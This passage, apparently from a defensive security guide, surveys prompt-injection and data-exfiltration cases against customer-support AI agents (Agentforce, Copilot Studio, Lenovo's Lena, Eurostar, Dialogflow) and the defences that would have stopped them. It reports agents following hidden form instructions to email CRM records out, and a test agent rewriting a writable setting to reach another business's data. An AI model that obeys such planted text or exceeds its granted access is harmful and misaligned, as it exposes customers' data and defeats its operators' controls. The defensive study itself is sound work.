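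If the model names the account to access, it can retrieve the wrong data even when the software checks that the account is allowed. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in software shared by many businesses, such as hotels, where one manager may be entitled to see several. The manager's assistant is working on one hotel, but a plausible request leads the model to request data from another. The software hands over the data because the manager has rights to both hotels.

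In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, the models made such a request 26 times, and the tool granted it every time. The check worked as its programmers intended, but it tested whether the manager was ever allowed to see that hotel, when it should have tested whether the hotel was part of the current task.

The researchers then removed the business's identifier from the tool so that the model could not name another business. This stopped the tool from serving such requests, but in 12 of 56 trials the agent got around the restriction by changing the stored setting that recorded which business it was working for, which the test had left writable. A session that holds Ana's customer number also has to be inaccessible to the model.

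Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of popular toolkits for building agents, including LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checked whether the particular account or amount in a call was allowed. A developer who gives a chatbot a refund tool still has to write the code that limits who can receive a refund and how much.

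The choice of model affects how often those checks are needed. In a test of 27 models reported by Mellafe Zuvic, planted instructions led cheaper models to attempt a forbidden action about 60% of the time, compared with 19% for the most capable models. These attempts took place in a closed test environment, so the figures are not rates of real breaches. But cheaper models are attractive for customer support because companies pay for many routine conversations.

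### Zenity's copy of a McKinsey support agent

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. Customers emailed their requests to a shared inbox. Without human help, the agent looked up each customer's history, chose the right consultant and forwarded the request with the relevant background. The security firm Zenity thought the design looked risky and built a simplified copy to attack, as Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes.

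The copy had the same main parts as the original. It read every email sent to its inbox, no matter who sent it. It had a file listing which employee looked after which customer, a tool for fetching records from the CRM software Salesforce, a tool for sending email, and detailed instructions for using them. According to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025), the copy was connected to a Salesforce test environment and exposed no real customer records.

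Zenity's researchers attacked the agent by email, posing as an outsider who knew only the inbox's address. Their first messages contained prompt injections that made the agent reply with the name of its file and a list of its tools. Another message made it send the contents of the file, which had about ten rows. The last message made it fetch customer records from Salesforce and email them to the researchers. No employee had to click on or approve anything.

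The demonstration extracted dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit in one email, though Zenity Labs describes the result as the exfiltration of the company's entire CRM. An attacker could presumably have obtained more records by sending more emails. The researcher used a copy of McKinsey's agent, so the demonstration doesn't show that anyone took data from McKinsey or that its own agent lacked further protections.

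#### Microsoft's fix and the 3,500 agents

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. Zenity published its report on July 7, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025).

Microsoft didn't explain the fix in detail. Zenity tested it and concluded that it was mainly a filter that detects prompt injections and blocks them before they reach the agent. The original messages stopped working, but Zenity warned that attackers could rephrase them. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, calls such filters soft boundaries and recommends hard boundaries, which work however a message is worded.

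Zenity also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter about the research. Mitchell reported that Zenity considered all of them "wide open" to similar attacks. However, the newsletter does not indicate that Zenity tested each agent or checked what data the agents could reach, and some may only answer questions about opening hours.

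Companies can easily expose an agent by mistake, though. Microsoft's *copilot studio agent security* (2026) lists agents that require no authentication and agents shared too widely among staff as common configuration errors. Copilot Studio requires authentication by default, so someone has turned it off for the agents that lack it.

#### What would have stopped the attack

Zenity recommends specifying exactly which email addresses can trigger an agent. That suits an internal agent, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from people the company doesn't know. A list of known customers would help a little, although a sender's address is weak proof of identity.

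Two limits on the tools would have given more protection. The agent needed only one customer's history at a time, but its Salesforce tool could fetch anyone's. Code outside the model could have matched the incoming email to one account and restricted the lookup to that account. The agent also needed to email only the company's own consultants, but its email tool accepted any address. If the tool had accepted only staff addresses, the attacker's message could still have altered the agent's behavior, but at worst a consultant would have received an email full of customer records. This would perhaps have been a reportable mistake, though the data would have stayed inside the company.

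### Counting the records within reach

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task needs. Suppose Ana is one of a shop's 50,000 customers, and the shop's CRM holds one profile, four orders and two support tickets for each customer. Limiting the chatbot to Ana's records while it helps her would reduce the number it can access from 350,000 to seven.

| What the tool can read | Records within reach | Customers affected |
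|---|---|---|
| The whole CRM | 350,000 | 50,000 |
| Any order, by number | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| All records of the logged-in customer | 7 | 1 |
| Status and date of that customer's orders | 4, without addresses | 1 |

A tool with full CRM access can reach the records of all 50,000 customers. Limiting it to one customer, Ana, protects the other 49,999 even if the model fails completely, because the software won't fetch their data whatever request the model generates. Someone who steals Ana's password can reach only her seven records.

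If each order includes a name and address, the lookup by order number exposes every customer of the shop, even though it returns only one order at a time. A program making one request a second would retrieve all 200,000 orders in less than two and a half days. A cap on the number of requests would slow the program down and might give the shop time to notice, but the tool would still return strangers' addresses.

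Most of Ana's questions, including the one about her kettle, need only the last tool in the table. When she wants to redirect a parcel, the shop can add a second tool that can change the delivery address of one of her open orders, but not the price or the email address on her account. If tasks need different levels of access, OWASP suggests going further and using a separate agent for each.

An assistant for the shop's employees is harder to restrict because they may need to open any of the 50,000 accounts during a year, though not all at once. If the software ties the assistant to the ticket on an employee's screen, the assistant can reach only seven records while the employee helps Ana and a different seven while the employee helps Tom. This also limits the harm if a customer's form or message contains a hidden instruction.

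These limits take work to build and can slow a system down. In a production database that Baig and colleagues measured, one way of writing the filter made queries 57 times slower. Another way restored the speed, provided the database had an index on the column that identifies the owner. The best place for the filter is the database itself. If a programmer forgets the filter there, the query fails with an error and someone fixes it. When the filter is only in the application, a query that bypasses it returns everybody's records and appears to work.

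## Handling messages and forms written by outsiders

Most of a support agent's job is reading text written by outsiders, such as customers' emails, contact forms from people without accounts, and notes that sellers and carriers add to orders. Any of this text can contain an indirect prompt injection, and a company can't stop strangers from attempting one. Whether a successful injection exposes anyone's data depends on what else the agent can do.

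Suppose Ana's shop has a public form for cafés that want to buy kettles in bulk. Submissions go into the CRM, and each morning an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the new ones. A stranger submits the form with instructions for the assistant in the comments box. The stranger has no login and never chats with anyone, but the assistant reads the comment while working for the employee, who can open all 50,000 accounts. If the assistant can also send email, it may send Ana's address to the stranger, and the employee may see only a normal summary.

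### The combination that leaks data

The attack on the shop needs an agent that reads text from strangers, can reach private records and can send information out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, an article about a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) adds that most agents in use have all three abilities, because together they make an agent useful.

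Removing any one of them stops the leak, even if the model follows all of the stranger's instructions. The shop also loses a service with each one it removes.

| What the shop removes | Why the data stays safe | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | The instructions never reach the model | The assistant can't read forms, emails or most tickets |
| Private records | The model has only public information to send | The assistant can't answer questions about an order or account |
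| Every way out | The model can read records but can't pass them on | The assistant can't email customers or show outside links and images |

The shop can make a different choice for each task. Summarising the morning's forms requires strangers' text but no customer records, so the assistant that does it doesn't need access to the CRM. Answering Ana's question about her kettle requires her records, but the reply goes to Ana, who is entitled to see them.

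Having one assistant read outsiders' messages and another open customer accounts helps only if the outsiders' words never reach the second assistant. A summary written by the first may still contain instructions hidden in the original message.

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. This fits customer support, where an agent can hardly avoid customers' messages and records but seldom needs to write to an address the company has never seen. Blocking every outgoing route is harder than it sounds, though, because many ordinary features send data out.

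A tool that edits records can also expose data. In August 2025 Zenity demonstrated an attack on Salesforce's AI assistant, Einstein, that began with a sign-up form on the victim's website. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that the researchers said they had rerouted all customer interactions through their own systems. Salesforce had fixed the flaw on July 11. If a company blocks outgoing messages but lets an agent change customers' contact details, its own staff may later send data to an attacker.

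### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

In 2025, the security firm Noma Security demonstrated that an outsider could extract CRM data by using two Salesforce products together: Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents, and Web-to-Lead. Web-to-Lead puts submissions from a public web form straight into the CRM as leads, which are records of possible customers. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak. The demonstration involved a sales form, but a support form that feeds a CRM carries the same risk.

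According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma put its instructions in the form's description field. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the field's limit as about 42,000 characters, which is far more than a sales enquiry needs. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce a routine question about incoming leads. The agent then carried out both the employee's request and the hidden instructions, which told it to look up sensitive lead information in the CRM.

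The data leaked through the web address of an image. When a page includes an image from another website, the browser requests it from that address, and whoever runs the website can read the whole address. A hijacked AI agent can write private data into the address, so the data leaks as soon as the page tries to load the image.

Salesforce defended against this with a list of domains from which its pages could load content. But one Salesforce-related domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The list still worked as intended, but an attacker could now own one of the allowed domains. A company that keeps such a list therefore has to renew each domain on it or remove the domain before its registration lapses.

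Noma reported the ForcedLeak flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates the fixes to September 8 and the public announcement to September 25. The severity score was initially 9.1 out of 10 and later rose to 9.4. The flaw affected every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

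Salesforce took back the expired domain and began enforcing a list of Trusted URLs, so that Agentforce could no longer send output to web addresses outside the list. The company accurately described this as a control for use "after a successful prompt injection." The fix blocked one way of sending data out, but the agent remained just as likely to follow instructions written by outsiders.

The Hacker News also passed on advice to search existing leads for suspicious submissions. Companies can easily forget this step, but a planted instruction stays in the CRM after the vendor's fix. It can take effect months later if an employee connects a new agent that can send data out by a different route.

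### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

In April 2026 Capsule Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, published two more demonstrations, each starting with a form and ending with an email.

ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, the Microsoft tool that Zenity had attacked a year earlier. Some companies set up their agents to act on forms submitted through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists. Capsule wrote a comment that imitated a system message, and Copilot Studio added it to the agent's instructions without sanitizing it. The agent then searched connected SharePoint lists for customer data and emailed it to an outside address through Outlook. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) lists names, addresses and phone numbers among the data the agent could reach.

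Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it eleven days later and fixed it on its own systems on January 15, 2026, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft also gave the flaw a catalogue number, CVE-2026-21520, a step Capsule considered "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. The number helps buyers because security teams track such entries. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* classes the flaw as command injection, the category for software that runs untrusted text as a command.

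According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), Microsoft scored the vulnerability 7.5 out of 10, rated it "critical" on its own scale, and listed it as not exploited. The attack required no login and no action by any employee.

VentureBeat advised companies to check their logs from November 24 to January 15 for signs of an attack. That window is probably too short, because November 24 is when Capsule found the flaw. An agent could have been vulnerable since the day its owner connected it to a form, so a careful company would search its logs from that day.

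#### Did data leak after Microsoft's patch?

Accounts of ShareLeak disagree about whether the patch worked. Claw Times reported that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration." VentureBeat's headline suggests the same, since it mentions the patch first and the data leak second.

The body of VentureBeat's article describes a different sequence, in which Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's testing but the data still left. CSO Online also reports that the data left despite a warning, and that Microsoft patched the flaw after Capsule reported it. Neither article describes a test in which data escaped after January 15. Claw Times cites VentureBeat for its account, so it adds no independent evidence.

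The warnings probably failed before the patch, and apparently nobody has reported a failure of the patch. This doesn't prove that the patch would stop a differently worded attack.

A security tool detected the attack, but the email still went out. Microsoft's data loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive data leaving a company, did not respond because the agent had used Outlook in a way the system treated as authorised.

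#### Salesforce's reply to PipeLeak

PipeLeak, a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce, let an outsider give the agent instructions through a public lead form. When an employee asked the agent to review that lead, it fetched other leads and emailed them out. The Trusted URLs feature did not prevent this because it restricted web addresses, and the data left by email.

The agent could send many records at once. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the testers had not reached any limit and that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM." The first claim is a test result, but the second is Paz's prediction, and his company announced $7 million in funding on the same day. A missing limit is still a flaw, because an employee reviewing one lead doesn't need an agent that can email thousands of records. The employee in the test also saw no sign that the agent had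 sent any data out.

Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific." It pointed to an optional setting that requires a human to approve the agent's actions. Paz objected that if a person must approve every operation, "it's not really an agent."

Customers who had turned on approval could have stopped the email, as Salesforce said, but most companies keep a vendor's default settings, so the vendor is largely responsible for what those settings allow. Salesforce seems to have accepted this soon afterwards. Claw Times relays a later statement that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now requires human confirmation by default when an agent sends email. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* also describes both flaws as fixed. When Capsule published its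 findings, Salesforce had issued no CVE number or public advisory for PipeLeak, so customers who relied on those would not have known to look for past misuse.

### SalesBleed, a way around the earlier fix

On September 24, 2026, Zenity published another set of Agentforce flaws, which it named SalesBleed. The attack again came through a Web-to-Lead form. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that it bypassed Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak.

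Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the check misread certain web addresses and let them through. Data could then leave in the address of an image, as in ForcedLeak, or through Slack, a workplace messaging service that opens links automatically to show previews. Nobody had to click. Agentforce sometimes showed the employee a message that it had blocked the content when the data had already left.

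The demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Zenity pointed out that it could have targeted any data the agent's search tool could reach, which typically includes customers' accounts and contacts. The agent did not need that access to process one new lead.

Zenity also found that an outsider could make Agentforce post messages in a company's Slack discussions without approval and without clearly showing who had caused them. Employees who would distrust an email from a stranger may well trust a link posted by their own company's agent.

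Zenity reported the flaws to Salesforce on June 1. Poireault reports that Salesforce fixed the URL check on August 18, and Antipov reports that Zenity confirmed the fix a day later. The Slack changes took longer, and risky Slack actions now require the user's confirmation by default. By September 21, sixteen weeks after its report, Zenity had confirmed that the whole attack no longer worked. The flaws have no CVE number, and 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no public evidence that attackers had used them.

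Other vendors have the same problem. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 3, 2026) described three new ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot using a malicious email, without the victim clicking anything. Copilot is an office assistant, not a support chatbot, but it also processes strangers' messages together with private files.

### Comparing the defences

Salesforce and Microsoft mostly fixed the specific vulnerabilities that researchers had shown them. A company that buys an agent can add its own restrictions, and the four form attacks give some idea of which ones would have helped.

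| Restriction | ForcedLeak | ShareLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links and images only from addresses the company controls | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stops the leak if the check has no gaps |
| Email only to the company's own staff | No effect | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| No access to other people's records while reading a form | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops the leak, but not the Slack messages |

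The defense in the last row is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone listing every way data could leak. It applies the principle of least privilege to a single task.

#### Filters

An input filter checks text for injections before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's response for sensitive data or suspicious actions. Both are easy to add to an existing agent, but they depend on recognising an attack.

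Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade," because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits 300 forms has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Submitting a web form is free. A limit on submissions would slow the attacker down, but one success may be enough to extract many records.

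Support messages are also unusually hard to filter, because nearly all of them ask for something. "Please send a copy of my invoice to my accountant" is an instruction to email financial data to a third party, and it may be legitimate. A filter strict enough to stop attackers who imitate such requests will also delay honest customers. Attackers can also spread an instruction over several harmless-looking messages, according to Capsule research reported by VentureBeat, so a filter that examines each message separately may miss it.

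More resistant models reduce the number of successful attacks, but other limits are still needed. Mellafe Zuvic reported a 19% rate for the most capable models, which would be far too high if the model were the only safeguard.

Capsule sells a more elaborate filter, which uses small language models to check every tool call before it runs. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that judging intent "cannot always work" and that it is better to watch what agents do. Both companies sell the method they recommend. Copilot Studio lets outside security software approve or block a tool call. A company can use that connection for a second model or for a plain rule, such as one that blocks email to unknown addresses, which produces the same result every time.

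Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attacks and can alert staff to determined ones. But a warning should halt the agent until someone has looked at it. In the ShareLeak test, the agent continued despite the warning.

#### Restricted destinations

Salesforce's control replaces any untrusted web address in the agent's output with a harmless placeholder. According to PromptArmor, a security firm, this stops the browser from making the request that would leak the data and leaves the user no malicious link to click. The control is stronger than a filter that looks for injections because it works however the attack is worded. ForcedLeak and SalesBleed show that it can fail if the list of trusted addresses is poorly maintained or the code that reads addresses is flawed.

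A support chatbot rarely needs a long list of allowed sites. Ana's shop could allow links only to its own help pages and the carrier's tracking page, and show no outside images, without customers noticing much.

PipeLeak showed that email needs a separate restriction. VentureBeat recommends that Copilot Studio agents send email only within the organisation. This suits an agent that passes requests to staff, but an agent that answers customers has to write to outsiders. For such an agent, the software can take the recipient's address from the account linked to the ticket and ignore any address the model supplies.

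In these attacks, the person who filled in the form is the attacker. Restricting the agent's replies to that person therefore protects other customers only if the agent can't open their records while it writes the reply.

#### Human confirmation

Human confirmation means the agent drafts a message and an employee decides whether to send it. This can stop an attack that every automatic check has missed, because most people would question why a café's enquiry requires an email containing a list of other customers' addresses.

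Paz's objection applies most strongly to requiring approval for every operation, which few companies need. Suppose the shop's agent sends 400 emails a day, of which 380 go to the address on the customer's account and contain only that customer's data. If the software can verify both facts, an employee has to review only the other 20. Reviewing those carefully probably gives better protection than hurrying through all 400.

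The employee must see the real recipient and the full text. The agent's summary is not enough, because the attacker may be influencing what the agent writes.

Confirmation also protects only the actions it covers. In ForcedLeak, data leaked when a browser loaded an image, which wouldn't normally require approval. Another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that such an email could contain outside images, so data might leak when the user opened it. Exempting internal messages from approval is safe only if those messages can't load anything from outside.

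#### Keeping strangers' text away from tool decisions

The defences above mostly assume that a stranger's text may control the model. A different approach is to design the agent so that this text can't determine which tools the agent uses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) takes this approach with ten kinds of agent, starting each time with a simple, vulnerable design and then improving it. For a customer-service chatbot, it applies the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns.

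With an action selector, the model only matches a request to an action from a fixed list, and the action's results don't return to the model. If Tom Reed writes a complaint about his kettle, the model picks "check delivery status." Ordinary code then takes Tom's customer number from his session, fetches the status and puts it into a prepared reply. An injection in the complaint could make the model pick the wrong action, but it couldn't add a new one or change whose order the code looks up.

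Context minimisation removes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. For example, the model might use Tom's message to write a search query for the help pages. The software would then delete the message, and the model would write its answer from the search results. Instructions in the message could still distort the search, but they would no longer be in the context when the model wrote to Tom.

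Both patterns bring back some of the limits of the scripted bots that companies replaced. The model still understands requests in the customer's own words, but it can't take actions that weren't defined in advance. If Ana asks in one message to redirect a parcel, combine it with another and keep the gift wrapping, a fixed list of actions probably won't cover her request, and the chatbot will have to pass her to a human.

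The shop can handle its bulk-order form with a mostly fixed procedure. One model without tools can sort each form into wholesale, returns, complaints or other, and code can reject any other answer. An injection can then, at worst, send the form to the wrong queue. An employee can read the comment as plain text, with links and images disabled. The shop loses its automatic summary, but the comment is only a few lines long.

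For less predictable work, the same paper describes a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If the plan is to read a form, open the sender's account and draft a reply, instructions in the form can't make the agent search the whole CRM as well. The form can still influence the wording of the draft, so the shop would also have to restrict the reply's recipient and the records the agent can open.

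## Securing the chat window, the hosting platform and connected software

Customer data can leak even when nobody has tricked the model. The web page that shows a support chatbot's replies, the server it runs on, and its connections to the CRM and other software can all have types of flaws that programmers have known about for decades. Rehme, Piontek and Marx argue in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent* that the most severe flaws in AI assistants often don't involve prompt injection.

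Most of the fixes are old too, so a company can demand them from a vendor without waiting for new research. But a chatbot can make a familiar flaw more harmful, because it generates text that no programmer has checked and often has access to more customer data and more connected systems than an ordinary web page.

### Lenovo's chatbot and the support worker's browser

Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 when researchers tested it in 2025. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how a single message made Lena write a reply containing web code. Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history. If the customer then asked for a human, the support worker's browser loaded the history and ran the code.

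The code sent the browser's session cookie to a server that the researchers controlled. A website gives the browser this small piece of data after login so that the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Anyone who copies a support worker's cookie may be able to use the support system as that worker. Cybernews warned that an intruder could have opened other customers' live chats, and possibly their past conversations.

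This was a researcher's demonstration, and Cybernews did not report opening any customer's chats. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot* reports that the researchers found the flaw and told Lenovo on July 22, 2025. Lenovo acknowledged the report on August 6 and had dealt with the flaw by August 18. According to CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot*, it is unclear whether criminals had exploited the flaw before then.

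In cross-site scripting, a web page runs code supplied by an outsider. In the classic case, someone types code into a comment box and the site runs it in the next visitor's browser. Programmers learned to clean whatever visitors type, but a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own system, which they may be more inclined to trust. Cleaning the customer's message isn't enough, because the model can write code that the message only describes.

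Transferring the chat to a human made the flaw a threat to other customers. Without the transfer, the code would have run only in the attacker's browser and could have stolen only the attacker's own session.

#### Output sanitization

Output sanitization means removing or disabling any code in a reply before a browser displays it. One method is encoding, which makes the browser show the code as ordinary characters instead of running it. Another is to delete all code except the code for a few permitted kinds of formatting. Ana's shop could allow only bold type, lists and links to its own help pages. Encoding would suit a computer maker better, because its customers sometimes paste code into a chat and the support worker needs to read it.

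The shop has to make this check everywhere the conversation appears. Ana's chat about her kettle is visible in her own window, on the support worker's screen and in the CRM ticket, and each may come from a different supplier. Cybernews also recommends cleaning text before storing it. This helps, but the check at display matters more, because a transcript that is harmless on today's screen may contain something that next year's software runs as code.

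Cybernews also recommends a content security policy, which lists the sources from which a page may load scripts and images. If code gets past the sanitization, the browser can still block it, or block an image from an unlisted server. Someone has to maintain the list because a listed domain can expire, as happened at Salesforce.

#### Protecting the worker's session

A company can also make sessions harder to steal by marking the session cookie so that code in the page cannot read it. The code could still read the customer details on the worker's screen, so the company needs sanitization as well.

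If someone copies a session cookie, a short session limits how long it works. The support system can also reject a cookie that appears on another device, and ask for a second proof of identity before anyone exports records. These measures inconvenience support workers, who may have to log in more often during a shift. Limiting each worker's access to the ticket they have open is less disruptive and reduces what a thief could read.

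### Eurostar's editable conversation history

Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, found a similar display flaw in rail company Eurostar's chatbot, and a less familiar one in how it handled conversation history. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* explains that the customer's browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with every new message. The system sometimes cryptographically signed a message to show that the message had passed a content check.

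The server did not enforce these checks properly. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, the server validated only the most recent messages, so a customer could alter earlier ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the testers got past the chatbot's restrictions, extracted internal system information and put web code into its replies.

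Web programmers have long known not to trust data from a browser, because the user can change it. Trusting it is a more serious mistake with a language model, because the model's only record of the conversation is the history in its context. If someone rewrites that history, the model continues from the rewritten version.

The simplest fix is to store the conversation on the server and accept only the new message from the browser. A company that prefers to keep the history in the browser can sign every message, but its server must then check all the signatures and the order of the messages on every request.

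Many small websites have the same weakness. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 chatbot plugins and found that eight of them, used by 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history without checking it. Forged history made attempts to misuse the chatbots three to eight times as effective. The study left out more expensive services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the researchers considered less prone to these flaws. An earlier poster about the research, from the ACTION AI Institute, reports that three plugins on more than 250 university websites exposed documents uploaded by administrators, even without forged history. Some of these documents may have contained private details such as email addresses.

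The flaws in Eurostar's chatbot do not appear to have exposed any customer data. In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar says the chatbot answered general questions and was never connected to customer accounts. SiliconANGLE also reports that it had no link to sensitive customer data. The testers didn't show that their code could run in anyone else's browser, which makes this demonstration less serious than the Lenovo one. They warned that the same flaws could become serious if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle bookings.

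Eurostar was slow to respond to the report. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* dates the first warning to June 11, 2025. The testers had no answer until they found Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn on July 7. Eurostar had apparently outsourced the handling of such reports around that time and had no record of the warning. It also accused the testers of blackmail. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws, but if the chatbot had had access to bookings, customers would have been exposed throughout the delay.

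### Google's shared environment for chatbots

A company that rents a chatbot platform can't inspect most of it. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building text and voice chatbots, many of which answer customers. The flaw let someone who could edit one chatbot take control of others.

The flaw was in Code Blocks, a feature that lets developers add their own short programs to a conversation, for example to check the format of an order number. Google ran these programs in an environment it managed. Within a Google Cloud project, all the chatbots that used the feature shared one environment, and a program from any of them could change the software that ran the others' programs.

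Varonis, a data security firm, tested the flaw only in its own Google project. It found that an intruder could read full conversations and make a chatbot ask customers for their passwords. Weak separation between programs on a shared server is an old problem, but a chatbot gives the intruder an unusually convincing way to exploit it, because the request for a password would appear in the company's own chat window, in a conversation the customer had started.

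To use the flaw, an attacker needed permission to edit a chatbot in the project, so the attacker would realistically have been a dishonest insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026). Permission to edit even an unimportant chatbot was enough. Suppose Ana's shop had one chatbot for opening hours and another for refunds, both using Code Blocks in the same project, and an outside agency edited the first. Someone who stole the agency's login could have read the refund conversations too.

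#### Seven months from report to full fix

Varonis found and reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June, about seven months after the report. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, Google said it had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to take any action. Varonis was not aware of any attacks either.

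The lack of evidence that anyone misused the flaw is only modestly reassuring, because Google's logs did not record changes to the shared software. The logs did record edits to the chatbots, so Varonis advises customers to look for edits by unexpected people or at unusual times. It also advises them to confirm that they approved every Code Block still in use. Customers have nothing to install, as Google said, but they have to check for past misuse themselves.

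INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes another Dialogflow CX flaw, which Google patched on March 15, 2026. It could have let a logged-in user with certain roles take over an entire project by importing a harmful playbook, a routine that guides the chatbot's conversations. Both flaws gave people with permission to work on a chatbot a way to gain much wider access. A company should therefore grant that permission as carefully as it grants access to customer records.

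#### Isolation between chatbots

Isolating chatbots from one another prevents an attacker who takes over one from reaching the others. Each chatbot should run its programs in a separate environment with its own credentials, and it should not be able to change the software it runs on.

Google's customers could not separate the chatbots within a project, but the sharing did not extend to other projects. A shop could have kept this attacker from reaching its refund chatbot by putting it in a separate project. Each extra project adds settings and permissions to maintain, so a small company might use one project for chatbots that read only public help pages and a separate one for each chatbot that can open accounts.

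Isolation should also restrict outgoing connections. Varonis found that the shared environment could contact any server on the internet, even if the customer had switched on Google's controls against data leaving the project. A chatbot's programs usually need to reach only a few systems, such as the shop's order database and the carrier. If the platform blocks all other connections, an intruder will have much more trouble sending transcripts out.

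### A debug setting that exposed access tokens

A single wrong setting can expose a whole system. Rehme and colleagues at the security firm SRLabs examined an AI assistant that a large organisation had put on the public internet. Its server was running in debug mode, which displays detailed technical information after an error to help programmers find the cause. Anyone who triggered an error could see this information, including the system prompt and the administrator's username and password.

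The password opened an administration page that had no second login check. The researchers could read every conversation, open every file users had uploaded and change the assistant's settings. The page also displayed users' access tokens, each of which is a string of characters that lets a program use another system on someone's behalf without a password until the token expires or someone cancels it.

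These tokens were still valid, and at least one let its holder look up anyone in the organisation's staff directory. The researchers confirmed this with one sample request. The directory held millions of accounts for current and former employees.

The flaws put the assistant's users and the organisation's workforce at risk. Rehme and colleagues did not name the organisation or describe the assistant as a customer-service tool. Its users logged in through the organisation's own identity system, so they were probably staff, as in the ServiceNow case. The researchers used exposed data and passwords to show how far an intruder could get. They did not report whether anyone else had found the page before them. The organisation has since fixed the flaws.

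An ordinary website running in debug mode can also leak its administrator's password. The mistake was worse with the AI assistant because so many conversations, files and tokens were stored in one place. Assistants often need tokens to search users' documents or calendars, and each token is another way into a connected system.

The company should first switch off debug mode on every public server, and an automatic check can block any release that has it on. The company should also close the administration page to the public internet and require a second proof of identity there. Even without those fixes, a token that could read only its owner's profile would have exposed one employee's profile rather than millions of profiles. The administration page also did not need to display complete tokens.

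### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Chatbot vendors hold access tokens for their customers' systems. Drift, a chat product from the software company Salesloft, let website visitors message a company and connected to that company's customer relationship management (CRM) system. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from many of the companies that used it.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. Between March and June 2025 the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. They then entered Drift's cloud account and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers stole data from customers' Salesforce systems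 from August 8 until at least August 18.

Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens as valid, so the attackers didn't have to trick a model or find a flaw in Salesforce. The chatbot mattered because so many companies had given it access to their customer records.

CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or why it kept the tokens in that cloud environment. Mandiant's final summary adds that the attackers copied secrets and program code, but it also doesn't explain how they first got in.

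#### How many companies, and what the thieves took

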